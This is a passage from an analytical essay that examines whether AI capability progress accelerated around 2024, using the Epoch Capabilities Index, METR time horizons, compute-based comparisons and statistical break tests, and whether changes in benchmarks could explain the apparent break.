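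GPT-4.5 also did worse than the relation would predict. GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60, and a tenfold increase in compute should have added 0.39 units at k = 0.168. GPT-4.5 reached 2.09, which leaves only 0.10 units for two years of better methods, when b should have risen by nearly 0.6 at the average rate. If b was rising slowly among non-reasoning models, o1's gain was more unusual than the table suggests. But the shortfall could also come from GPT-4's score, which is very uncertain, or from the slope, which was estimated from LLaMA models and may be too steep for much larger ones.

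GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller final training run to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, the stages that come after a model has learned to predict text. On a chart of capability against training compute, GPT-5 is above and to the left of GPT-4.5.

### Estimates from single benchmarks

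Ho and Berg estimated the gain from reasoning training without using the index. For GPQA Diamond, they fitted a sigmoid to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of pre-training compute. They then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's compute, which gave a gain of about 9 times.

They repeated this for two mathematics tests and for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they assumed to be Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Their central estimate of the gain is about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100. The gain depends on the test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, it was four times as high on a mock version of AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning improved scores by more than five percentage points on most of the benchmarks they examined, but made essentially no difference on about a tenth of them.

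These figures agree with the index calculation but aren't independent of it, since both use many of the same models and some of the same tests. Ho and Berg also warn that a very large gain may be only hypothetical, because there is too little data for a pre-training run many orders of magnitude larger than the one used for xAI's Grok 4.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, so Ho and Berg could separate the effects of training and longer thinking. Each contributed about equally. Because the two effects multiply, a total gain of 10 times would mean a factor of about 3 from each. So roughly half of what a training-compute chart shows as a better training method comes from using more compute on each answer.

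### Compute spent on each answer

Ho and Berg found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that extended thinking multiplied this by another 10 to 20. A user who switched from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 with extended thinking would therefore pay for 20 to 60 times as many tokens. Inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, can serve as a third horizontal axis.

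On a compute axis, a reasoning model is a curve, because its score rises with the amount of thinking allowed. A chart with one dot per model shows a single point on this curve, usually near the top. When a model has scores from several test settings, Ho and colleagues keep the best one. The December 2025 table from Epoch AI lists o1 at its high setting and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking. In the paper, that version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a capability of 2.22. The newer Claude Opus 4 is only slightly higher, at 2.26, but it was allowed just 16,000 tokens, a quarter as many.

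A made-up example shows how much the size of a jump can depend on the compute budget. The entries are index scores for an older model that gains little from extra compute and a reasoning model that gains a lot.

| Cost per task | Older model | Reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 128 | 127 | −1 |
| 10 cents | 130 | 135 | 5 |
| $1 | 131 | 141 | 10 |

If the chart shows the older model at its usual cost of one cent per task and the reasoning model at a dollar, the jump is 13 points. At equal cost, the jump is 10, 5 or 0 points, depending on the budget. The dollar row is the right one for someone asking what AI can do at any price. A company that handles millions of routine requests would care more about the first row, which shows no improvement.

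*The Price of Progress* (2025) combines price and score data from Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, and argues that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. It also finds that the price of reaching a given score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that pace, a score that costs 20 times the usual budget would fit within it after 1.3 to 1.9 years, so an analyst who held cost per task fixed would still see much of the rise from reasoning models, but a year or two later and probably more gradually.

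Prices are an imperfect stand-in for compute, because competition and cheaper hardware also lower them. Counting tokens avoids this problem, but a token from a large model takes more computation than a token from a small one.

### Compute that the chart misses

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that papers often don't report compute straightforwardly, so Epoch has to work it out from other details. A comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* adds that compute figures are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, which matter most for a break in 2024. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of three, b is wrong by 0.18 units, or more than seven months of ordinary progress. Comparing a reasoning model with its own predecessor is safer, because the two share most of their training and any error in the shared part cancels out.

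Distillation hides compute in a different way, because a distilled model's training compute leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. DistilBERT, an early example that Ho describes in his essay for Epoch AI, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of the training compute. On a compute chart, this looks like a large advance in method. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models for this reason. Putting them back changed the estimated fall in compute requirements only from about 6 times a year to 5, but the list of distilled models is uncertain. They mention the possibility that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. If it did, some of o3's success came from the same training run that seems to have produced so little improvement in GPT-4.5 itself.

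Reinforcement learning causes a subtler error. Suppose a developer raises its reinforcement-learning compute a hundredfold, from 0.1% of pre-training compute to 10%. Total training compute rises by only about 10%, so any benefit seems to take almost no extra compute. Another hundredfold increase would take reinforcement learning to ten times pre-training compute and multiply the total by ten. A method can therefore produce a nearly vertical rise on the chart once, while its share of total compute is small, but scaling it further then adds a lot to the total.

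Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, thinks this is what happened. From OpenAI's published results, he calculates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Such increases were possible because developers started from a very low base, and he expects them to become impractical soon. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* similarly argues that if reinforcement learning was only catching up with pre-training in scale, its lasting effect could be to bring METR's old trend forward by less than a year. That would be a level jump, one of the four shapes. But the ECI frontier was still rising at its faster rate in mid-2026, almost two years after o1-preview, so the catching up would have had to last a long time.

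The final training run also uses only part of the compute that goes into developing a model, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some of GPT-5's gain came from the experiments used to develop its methods. Plotting GPT-5 against its final run leaves out the compute those experiments used, so the gain looks as if it came from better methods alone.

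### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, include those experiments. In their model, compute helps twice, by making training runs larger and by paying for the experiments that improve algorithms. Both effects grow with total research compute, so the growth of METR's time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute:

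$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\ln R}{dt}$$

Y is the time horizon, R is total research and training compute, and c is a constant. If the growth rate of compute halves, a horizon that used to double every seven months doubles every fourteen.

The constant c exists only if the horizon rises as a fixed power of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose models differ in size but share a training method. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The fitted horizon grew as compute to the power 0.454. The ECI work gives a similar power of 0.44, found by combining k = 0.12, the value for Llama 3.1, with Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into time horizon. But both estimates use Llama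 3.1 models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different families.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays are longer if compute has diminishing returns.

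*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper on time horizons, predicts a milder effect because companies would put more money into better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues allow for little of this, since in their main model algorithms improve only through experiments that need compute. When they also count researchers' labour, halving compute growth lowers horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Their model also excludes the possibility that AI systems automate research and speed up algorithmic progress without more compute. The slowdown in compute growth hasn't happened so far. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed compute spending as growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic.

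If the date trend flattens around 2028, the gains from reasoning models may have run out, or compute may just be growing more slowly. Plotting against compute would help to tell which. The model assumes that horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If they sped up in 2024 while OpenAI's research compute kept growing steadily, as its estimated spending suggests, then c rose. If c doubled, for example, halving compute growth would only return the horizon to growing at its pace before reasoning models.

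## Fitting the curves and testing for a break

After choosing the scale, the baseline and the horizontal axis, an analyst tests for a break by fitting several curves to the same scores and comparing them. A more flexible curve fits the scores more closely even when the trend hasn't changed, so the comparison has to penalize flexibility. It also has to account for the analyst's freedom to pick the date that makes a break look strongest.

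### A line with a hinge

Least squares chooses the line that makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the scores as small as possible. That smallest sum is called the residual sum of squares, or RSS. To let the rate of progress change once, the analyst adds a hinge:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,\max(0,\ t-\tau)$$

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + c after it. The two pieces meet at τ, so this curve allows a slope change but no jump. A program fits a, b and c for each of many possible break dates and keeps the date with the smallest RSS. *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (Aghaei, Phillips and Kantz, 2025) used the same joined lines to map when warming trends on land changed.

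Epoch AI ran this test on the ECI in December 2025, using data on 149 models released over four years, 17 of which set a record. The best-fitting break date among 5,000 candidates was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a speed-up of 1.85 times. The hinge explained 96.5% of the variation in the record scores. A single line through the same scores rises 10.9 points per year and explains 94.1%, so both curves look good on a chart.

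The hinge can never fit worse than the line, because setting c to zero turns it back into the line. Two standard criteria add a penalty for each of the k fitted parameters:

$$\text{AIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + 2k \qquad \text{BIC} = n\ln\frac{\text{RSS}}{n} + k\ln n$$

Lower values of AIC and BIC are better. With 17 scores, each extra parameter adds a penalty of 2 points under AIC and 2.8 under BIC. The line has two parameters and the hinge has four, counting the break date. Epoch AI reports an AIC of 48.8 for the line and 43.6 for the hinge, and a BIC of 50.4 for the line and 47.0 for the hinge.

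Raising e to half of each gap gives rough odds in favour of the hinge of 13.5 to 1 under AIC and 5.7 to 1 under BIC. Using the BIC odds, someone who started with even odds would give the hinge a probability of 85%, and someone who started at 4 to 1 in favour of the line would give it 59%. AIC is known to favour extra parameters too readily in small samples. The usual correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to each score, which cuts the AIC odds from 13.5 to 1 to about 4 to 1.

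### Resampling the scores

Bootstrapping shows how much a result depends on the particular scores available. The analyst randomly draws a new data set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and runs the fit again. In 2,000 resamples of the 17 records, Epoch AI found that the hinge beat the line 90% of the time on AIC and about 80% of the time on BIC.

To compute its intervals, Epoch resampled the data and identified the record-setting models again in each resample. Any given model is missing from about 37% of resamples, so many of them lack the March 2023 GPT-4, which changes the old trend.

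| Quantity | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The new rate has a smaller relative uncertainty than the old one, and most of the uncertainty in the speed-up comes from the baseline. The estimated date of the break could be off by more than a year.

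### Other shapes through the same 17 scores

Epoch AI compared only the line and the hinge, and left smooth growth for later work. Its published table contains the record scores, so other curves are easy to fit. The first and third rows below match Epoch's results, and the rest come from least-squares fits to the same 17 scores. Three of the curves change on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Because that date comes from an outside event, it doesn't count as a fitted parameter.

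| Curve | Parameters | RSS | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 237 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 180 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Hinge at the best date, 8 April 2024 | 4 | 138 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Hinge at 12 September 2024 | 3 | 159 | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Level jump at 12 September 2024, one slope | 3 | 161 | 44.2 | 46.7 |
| Two separate lines, split at 12 September 2024 | 4 | 133 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

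Every curve with a break beats the single line by at least 3 points of BIC, but the curves with breaks differ from each other by less than a point. So the scores to the end of 2025 favoured some kind of change but couldn't show whether it was a level jump, a slope change or both. A jump of 7 points with an unchanged slope of 8.8 points a year fits about as well as a near-doubling of the rate. The two shapes predict very different records for November 2026, about 160 for the level jump and about 170 for the April hinge.

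The quadratic, whose slope climbs steadily from 6 to 16 points a year, ranks between the line and the breaks on BIC. Its BIC is 1.6 points worse than the April hinge's, and the resulting odds of about 2 to 1 in favor of the hinge are too weak to rule out smooth acceleration.

A significant break test wouldn't rule out a smooth upward curve either. Vera-Valdés (2026) proves in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* that if a trend curves upward continuously, a break test with enough data will still reject the straight line and return a break date, which need not mark any event. Vera-Valdés therefore tests directly for curvature in the climate record. The analogous claim for AI would be that progress has sped up since 2021, and the 17 scores support that better than any claim about when the speedup began.

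### METR's doubling time

METR had earlier seen signs of a speed-up in its time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* puts their doubling time since 2019 at 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240. It also finds o3 above the long-run trend (p = 0.006) and suggests that progress may have been faster in 2024 and early 2025. A later commentary, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, says the first estimate of the faster rate used only six models.

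More models and a revised task set then strengthened the case, lowering the doubling time since 2024 to 89 days. The case weakened slightly in March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted each model's success curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and GPT-4 lost nothing, the doubling time between them would rise from 151 days to about 159, which is far too small a change to remove the speed-up.

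The shape of the trend is harder to settle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve. On the newer data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that exponential growth fits as well as three alternative curves for the logarithm of the horizon: a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. Their forecasts differ widely, with an average date for reaching a one-month horizon of September 2028 under exponential growth and November 2027 under the quadratic. The analysis doesn't include a hinge, but when its author added METR's older models, the data showed a visible kink that was hard to fit with a single smooth curve.

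*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) instead models METR's data with two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. On this account, the speed-up is the steep part of the second curve, and capabilities will level off unless another breakthrough of the same size arrives, whereas under METR's exponential they keep rising.

The tasks could also cause a bend in the trend. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. They instead estimated the relation from the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both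 gains are tenfold. This matters for 2024 because, in METR's original estimates, the record horizon rose from 8.6 minutes in November 2023 to 22 minutes at o1-preview's release, entirely within that nearly flat range.

However, this probably doesn't explain the bend in METR's published chart. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched the horizons calculated under METR's straight-line assumption. That assumption seems to have averaged out the flat stretch, so the chart is closer to a general ability scale than its unit suggests.

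### Why the break comes before o1-preview

A break on 8 April 2024 is hard to attribute to reasoning models, since o1-preview came out five months later. Even the late end of Epoch's interval is more than three weeks before that release.

Part of the answer is that the hinge has to be continuous. Suppose that progress jumps by J points at date T and also speeds up from r₁ to r₂ points a year. If we extend the new line backwards, it meets the old one at

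$$T - \frac{J}{r_2 - r_1}$$

The two separate lines in the table have slopes of 8.3 and 13.5 points a year, with a jump of 4.7 points between them in September 2024. They cross 0.9 years earlier, in October 2023. A hinge can't jump, so it has to steepen before September 2024 to reach the later scores. Least squares places the break between the crossing point and the jump, so April 2024 is a plausible result. Epoch's interval doesn't account for this shift, because Epoch fits the same continuous shape to every resample.

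Fixing the hinge in September also worsens the fit only a little. RSS rises from 138 to 159, and BIC improves slightly because the date no longer counts as a parameter. The doubtful date of Gemini 1.5 Pro matters little here, since replacing that model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the record series moves the best break by only a few weeks.

Analyses of METR's data also give different dates for the break. Epoch AI found a speed-up of 40% in October 2024, a month after o1-preview was released. An informal online reanalysis put the break in early 2024. Its author refitted the hinge a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the record-setting models. The median break was in late April 2024, and half of the breaks were between late February and early May. But one in twenty was at the start of 2023 or earlier. These figures understate the uncertainty, because any two refits share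 most of their models. For a well-behaved estimate, the real spread would be about twice as wide.

If the change did begin in the spring of 2024, something other than long chains of reasoning must have started it. Developers may have begun using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks before they released models that reason at length. They may also have chosen better training data, with more software engineering in it. Training on human ratings is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT in January 2022. A change in the tests could also change the trend without any change in training. None of these explanations predicts a date precisely enough for 17 scores to confirm it.

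### What the search for a date does to significance

At the best April date, the change in slope is 3.2 standard errors from zero. If someone had named that date in advance, the p-value would be about 0.007. But the program chose the date because it made the change look large. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time at any one date, trying ten unrelated dates gives at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real increase in false alarms is smaller, but the ordinary threshold is still too low. In 1993 Donald Andrews derived higher thresholds for dates chosen by searching, and in 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the theory to several breaks.

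An analyst can also simulate the search by generating many series with the same noise but no break, running the full search on each, and counting how often the best date looks as good as the one found in the real data. Confidence intervals also need to account for the search. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' judgement in research, found a break in December 2025, after which one of its measures doubled every 3.0 months. The interval for that figure was 2.3 to 4.8 months with the date held fixed, and 1.7 to 5.0 months when the date was re-estimated for each resample.

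Choosing the break date from outside knowledge avoids having to search the data for it. With the hinge at 12 September 2024, when o1-preview was released, the change in slope is 2.6 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. This result is weaker than the April figure but easier to defend. The choice of date still isn't entirely independent of the scores, because analysts picked out o1-preview partly for its impressive scores.

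Repeating a test as new data arrive has the same effect as searching over dates. For each month from 1990 to 2025, Vera-Valdés tested whether global warming had accelerated by the end of that month, using five temperature data sets. With ordinary p-values, the tests detected acceleration from 2016 or 2017 in three of the data sets. After correction for the 432 repeated tests, they first detected it in 2023 or 2024 in those three, and never in the other two. An analyst who refits the AI trend after every major release, and announces a break as soon as p falls below 0.05, is also failing to correct for repeated tests.

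### Why successive records aren't independent

All of these p-values are calculated as if the 17 records were independent, but some plainly aren't. OpenAI's o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro are versions of o3 and GPT-5 that spend more computation on each answer, and all four are in the series. The rule for selecting records also makes them depend on each other. If a model scores too high by luck, the next few models may fail to beat it and be excluded from the data, which leaves a flat stretch followed by an apparent surge.

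Scores also share errors because models take the same tests. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, and that METR is therefore more confident in the slope than in any single horizon. An error that doubles all horizons leaves the slope unchanged. But an error confined to tasks of one length mostly affects models whose horizons were near that length, so it can create a bend in the trend.

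Lasting deviations cause a deeper problem. Suppose a lucky discovery adds 5 points to one model's score, and every later model builds on it. All the later scores are then 5 points higher, and least squares treats each one as separate evidence against the old line, even though they all reflect the same discovery. *Evidence on Slowing Progress in Longevity* (2026) addresses this problem in another record series, the highest life expectancy of any country. It tests yearly gains instead of levels, because past deviations accumulate in the levels. Over the full series, it puts the probability of any change in the average gain at only 7%, although the main source of the gains shifted from children to older people.

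Correcting for linked errors can raise the threshold considerably. In the temperature data, Vera-Valdés found that a result had to be about 2.5 standard errors from zero to count as significant at the 5% level, instead of the usual 1.96. With 17 scores and an ordinary hinge at a fixed date, the threshold is about 2.1. Raising it in the same proportion would give 2.7 or 2.8, and the September break, at 2.6, would just miss it. AI records may need a larger or smaller correction than monthly temperatures, so this shows only that the break clears the uncorrected threshold by a small margin.

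### False alarms in simulated data

Ho and colleagues tested their break detector on simulated data. In a typical run they created 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Capability rose in a straight line, with random noise, until it sped up at a chosen date. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only scores that weren't too close to 0% or 100%. They then estimated capabilities from these scores and fitted a hinge to the frontier. If the ratio of the hinge's two slopes exceeded a threshold, they counted an acceleration as detected.

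With moderate noise, the detector identified a doubling within two or three months when all models sped up. But on data with no acceleration, it gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a 50% probability to 72%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the detector to flag cases for further study.

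On the real data, the detector found a break in April 2024. Capability rose 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 after it, a ratio of 1.95, just short of the threshold of 2. Adding the sparse scores from before 2023 lowered the ratio to about 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

By their own rule, the method didn't detect an acceleration in 2024. This is only weak evidence against one, because half the estimates of a true doubling would fall below the threshold of 2 if they scattered evenly around the truth. The simulations may also overstate the false-alarm rate for this case, since they focused on catching an acceleration within months, while the real data ran for well over a year after the break. Still, a method that so often detects an acceleration in straight lines adds little to the evidence from BIC, especially as both use much the same scores.

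### Judging curves by their forecasts

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared curves by how well they predicted scores that they hadn't yet seen. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics tests, and an index built from the second version of WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each:

| Curve | Formula or rule |
|---|---|
| Global line | a + bt |
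| Reasoning split | A separate line for reasoning and non-reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line or a hinge, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at t₀ |

In expanding-window cross-validation, the analyst fits a curve to the early scores, measures how badly it predicts the later ones, adds the next score to the early group and repeats. If the yearly scores are 100, 110, 120, 140 and 160, a line fitted to the first three predicts 130 for the fourth, which is 10 too low. A line fitted to the first four predicts 150 for the fifth, again 10 too low. A line with a hinge at the third score, fitted to the first four, predicts the fifth exactly. The method needs no explicit penalty for extra parameters,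 because a curve that bends to follow noise will usually forecast badly.

Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It then repeated the comparison with some scores left out, and any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials stayed in the group of best performers. Epoch describes this as an approximate check, not a formal test.

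The reasoning split did best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started above the older line and then improved two to three times as fast, so the study found both a level jump and a slope change. But several smooth accelerating curves forecast nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch couldn't estimate a precise growth rate. The split also relies on hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to treat reasoning models as a separate kind.

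The three positive results overlap. The mathematics index uses FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of AIME, and the ECI also includes all three tests. METR's horizons come from separate tasks, mostly in software, but Epoch AI points out that all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics. The acceleration may be smaller in fields where programs can't check the answers.

WeirdML was the exception, as a single line forecast its scores best and Epoch found no sign of acceleration. A model taking this test has five attempts to submit working machine-learning code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. If so, this result would support the idea that reasoning models sped up progress mainly on the kinds of tasks they were trained on.

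But WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. If each score has an error of 2 points on a scale like the ECI's, a rate measured between two models a year apart has a standard error of 2.8 points a year. A true earlier rate of 8 points a year could easily be measured as anything from 2 to 14, so a line extrapolated from such a baseline could hide a doubling of the rate.

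## Whether new tests produced the 2024 break

Both the ECI and METR's time horizon bend upward in 2024, and analysts often use one to check the other. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calls the two bends consistent. *METR Time Horizons* acknowledges that METR's bend could come from the tasks METR chose, and cites the ECI as a sanity check. This check is much weaker if the two measures share a flaw.

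Gregory Lewis argues that changes in the tests could explain the apparent speed-up in 2024, though he doesn't deny that models improved. His essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 4 August 2026. He calls his own evidence "far from conclusive".

### What sets the size of a step

An analyst can rank models without knowing how far apart they are, but saying that progress doubled requires an interval scale, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. Benchmark scores alone don't supply such a scale. The ECI gets one from its link function, the logistic curve. With this curve, for a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. A different S-shaped curve would keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them. If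 every benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order, and any stretching of the scale that preserved that order would fit just as well.

Stretching the ECI scale by the right amount would therefore remove the 2024 break. In Epoch AI's fit, the ECI rose 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it. Real progress would have been steady if each point gained after the break represented 54% as much capability as each point gained before it.

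The scores alone can't rule that out, but a reasonable change of link function probably wouldn't have so large an effect. The clipped straight line that Ho and colleagues tried nearly agrees with the logistic curve in the middle of the range, where a model with many scores usually has some. Ho and colleagues reported the break only for the logistic version, so the smaller effect is expected but not confirmed. Lewis also considers the choice of curve a minor problem for the broad trend.

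The objection is stronger when people compare large steps. Using sparse early data, Ho and colleagues put the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1, although many people had been more impressed by GPT-4 than by GPT-5. They suggest that the early estimates may be unreliable, or that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made GPT-5 seem like a smaller advance. Lewis attributes the mismatch to the units, which needn't match anyone's sense of capability. More scores would show whether the early estimates were wrong, but not whether the units measure what people mean by capability.

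METR's horizon has a natural unit, the minute, but it raises the same difficulty. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Most analysts avoid this conclusion by plotting the logarithm, which makes every doubling count equally, but the log scale is also a choice. A METR employee, replying to a related worry in a comment on *How to game the METR plot*, says that many curves other than the logistic, fitted to each model's successes and failures, give the same exponential trend. That defends the way METR estimates each horizon, but it doesn't show that equal ratios of horizon are equal gains in capability.

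Commenters on Lewis's essay mostly accept his point about scales. One writes that basically everyone who works on these measures agrees with it. Another replies that different kinds of thermometer disagree too, and that engineers deal with this by checking whether a measure predicts the outcomes they need. Neither comment addresses his explanation of the 2024 break, which is a more specific claim about the tests.

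### How a sharper test can bend a straight line

Using Epoch's code, Lewis found that benchmarks released in 2024 or later average about 1.5 times the discrimination of earlier ones. Without the penalty that shrinks extreme parameter values, the ratio is about 2.

Suppose capability rises by one unit a year. An old test has difficulty 1 and slope 1, and a new test has difficulty 3 and slope 1.5. The year 2 model takes both. An analyst who doesn't know that the new test is steeper assumes both tests have slope 1.

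| Year | True capability | Old test | New test | Analyst's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 27% | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 73% | 18% | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | – | 50% | 3.5 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 82% | 5 |

The year 2 model scores 18% on the new test, a logit of −1.5, so the analyst places the test 1.5 units above that model, at 3.5. The year 3 model scores 50%, so it is also placed at 3.5, and the year 4 model is another 1.5 units higher. The index rises by 1 a year until year 2 and by 1.5 a year afterwards, even though the models improved at a constant rate.

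The false speed-up equals the ratio of the two slopes, so Lewis's ratios of 1.5 and 2 would make progress appear 1.5 and 2 times as fast. Epoch AI estimates a speed-up of 1.85 times for the ECI, so the effect is large enough to matter if nothing corrects for it.

The ECI corrects for a rise in discrimination by estimating a slope for each benchmark. With the right slope for the new test, the index in the example goes back to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. So the rise doesn't create a bend if the fit measures it accurately.

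The penalty makes the measurement a little less accurate. If the true ratio of slopes were 2 and the index used 1.5, steady progress would appear to speed up by a factor of 2/1.5, or 1.33. This estimate is rough because the real fit adjusts every parameter at once, but 1.33 is well short of 1.85. Lewis also thinks the penalty is probably too mild to matter much.

In a footnote, Lewis also gives an innocent explanation for the pattern in the slopes. Most of the scores come from fairly recent models. On much easier benchmarks, which tend to be older, those models all score close to the maximum, and the fitted slope then tends to be low. The pattern also has exceptions, such as ARC-AGI, from 2019, which has a much higher slope than WeirdML, from January 2025.

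### Tests that measure something different

Fitted slopes can't correct for a change in what the tests measure. Lewis says a possible cause of the 2024 break is that people "start giving reasoning tests to the reasoning models". He thinks newer benchmarks focus more on mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning, so a single capability scale fitted to them gives more weight to what reasoning models do best.

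The benchmark list that Ho and colleagues published partly supports this. Only two of its 17 benchmarks from before 2024, GSM8K and MATH Level 5, test mathematics or programming, compared with at least seven of the 22 from 2024 and 2025, including FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench. But the newer group also includes tests of creative writing, video understanding and working out where a photograph was taken, so it is hardly a set of reasoning tests.

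In the next example, models have two skills, recall and reasoning. Both improve by one unit a year until year 2. After that, developers put all their effort into reasoning, so reasoning improves by two units a year and recall stays the same. The old tests depend on the average of the two skills, and the new tests depend on reasoning alone. All tests have the same slope, and models released after year 2 take only the new ones.

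| Year | Recall | Reasoning | Average of the two | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The skills are equal until year 2, so the old and new tests give the same estimate of each model's ability and the fit shows no discrepancy. After that, the index rises twice as fast, although the average skill keeps rising at the old rate. The mistake would be detectable only by giving the later models the old tests, on which the year 3 model would perform like a 3 instead of a 4.

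Progress in reasoning did speed up, so it isn't obvious that this bend should count as an artefact. If Lewis is right about the mix of tests, the 2024 break may be a real acceleration in a narrower set of skills, and the index would be wrong only as a measure of average progress across skills. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming.

Krakauer found a pattern like the one in this example. Among models released from September 2024 on, a second factor seems to separate MATH and GPQA, where reasoning models do best, from MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. But he had only four such models, too few to confirm that the factor was real.

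Removing benchmarks at random, as Ho and colleagues did, doesn't show whether new tests produced the 2024 break, because most random subsets keep roughly the same mix of old and new tests.

Epoch AI's mathematics index is better evidence. All of its tests are in one subject, and it estimates a slope for every question instead of one for each benchmark. Epoch chose a loose penalty, under which 95% of the slopes fall within a factor of ten of the median, so the fit could account for much sharper questions. The index still accelerated. Lewis points out that MATH Level 5, its only part from before 2024, discriminates 30–40% less than the newer parts. He also thinks the bend looks smaller than the ECI's, as he would expect if sharper tests caused it, though he admits this may be wishful thinking. A difference in slopes isn't enough to explain the acceleration, because the index models it. For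 his explanation to work, the newer questions would have to test a different kind of mathematics from the older ones, which is possible, since FrontierMath is much closer to research than MATH is.

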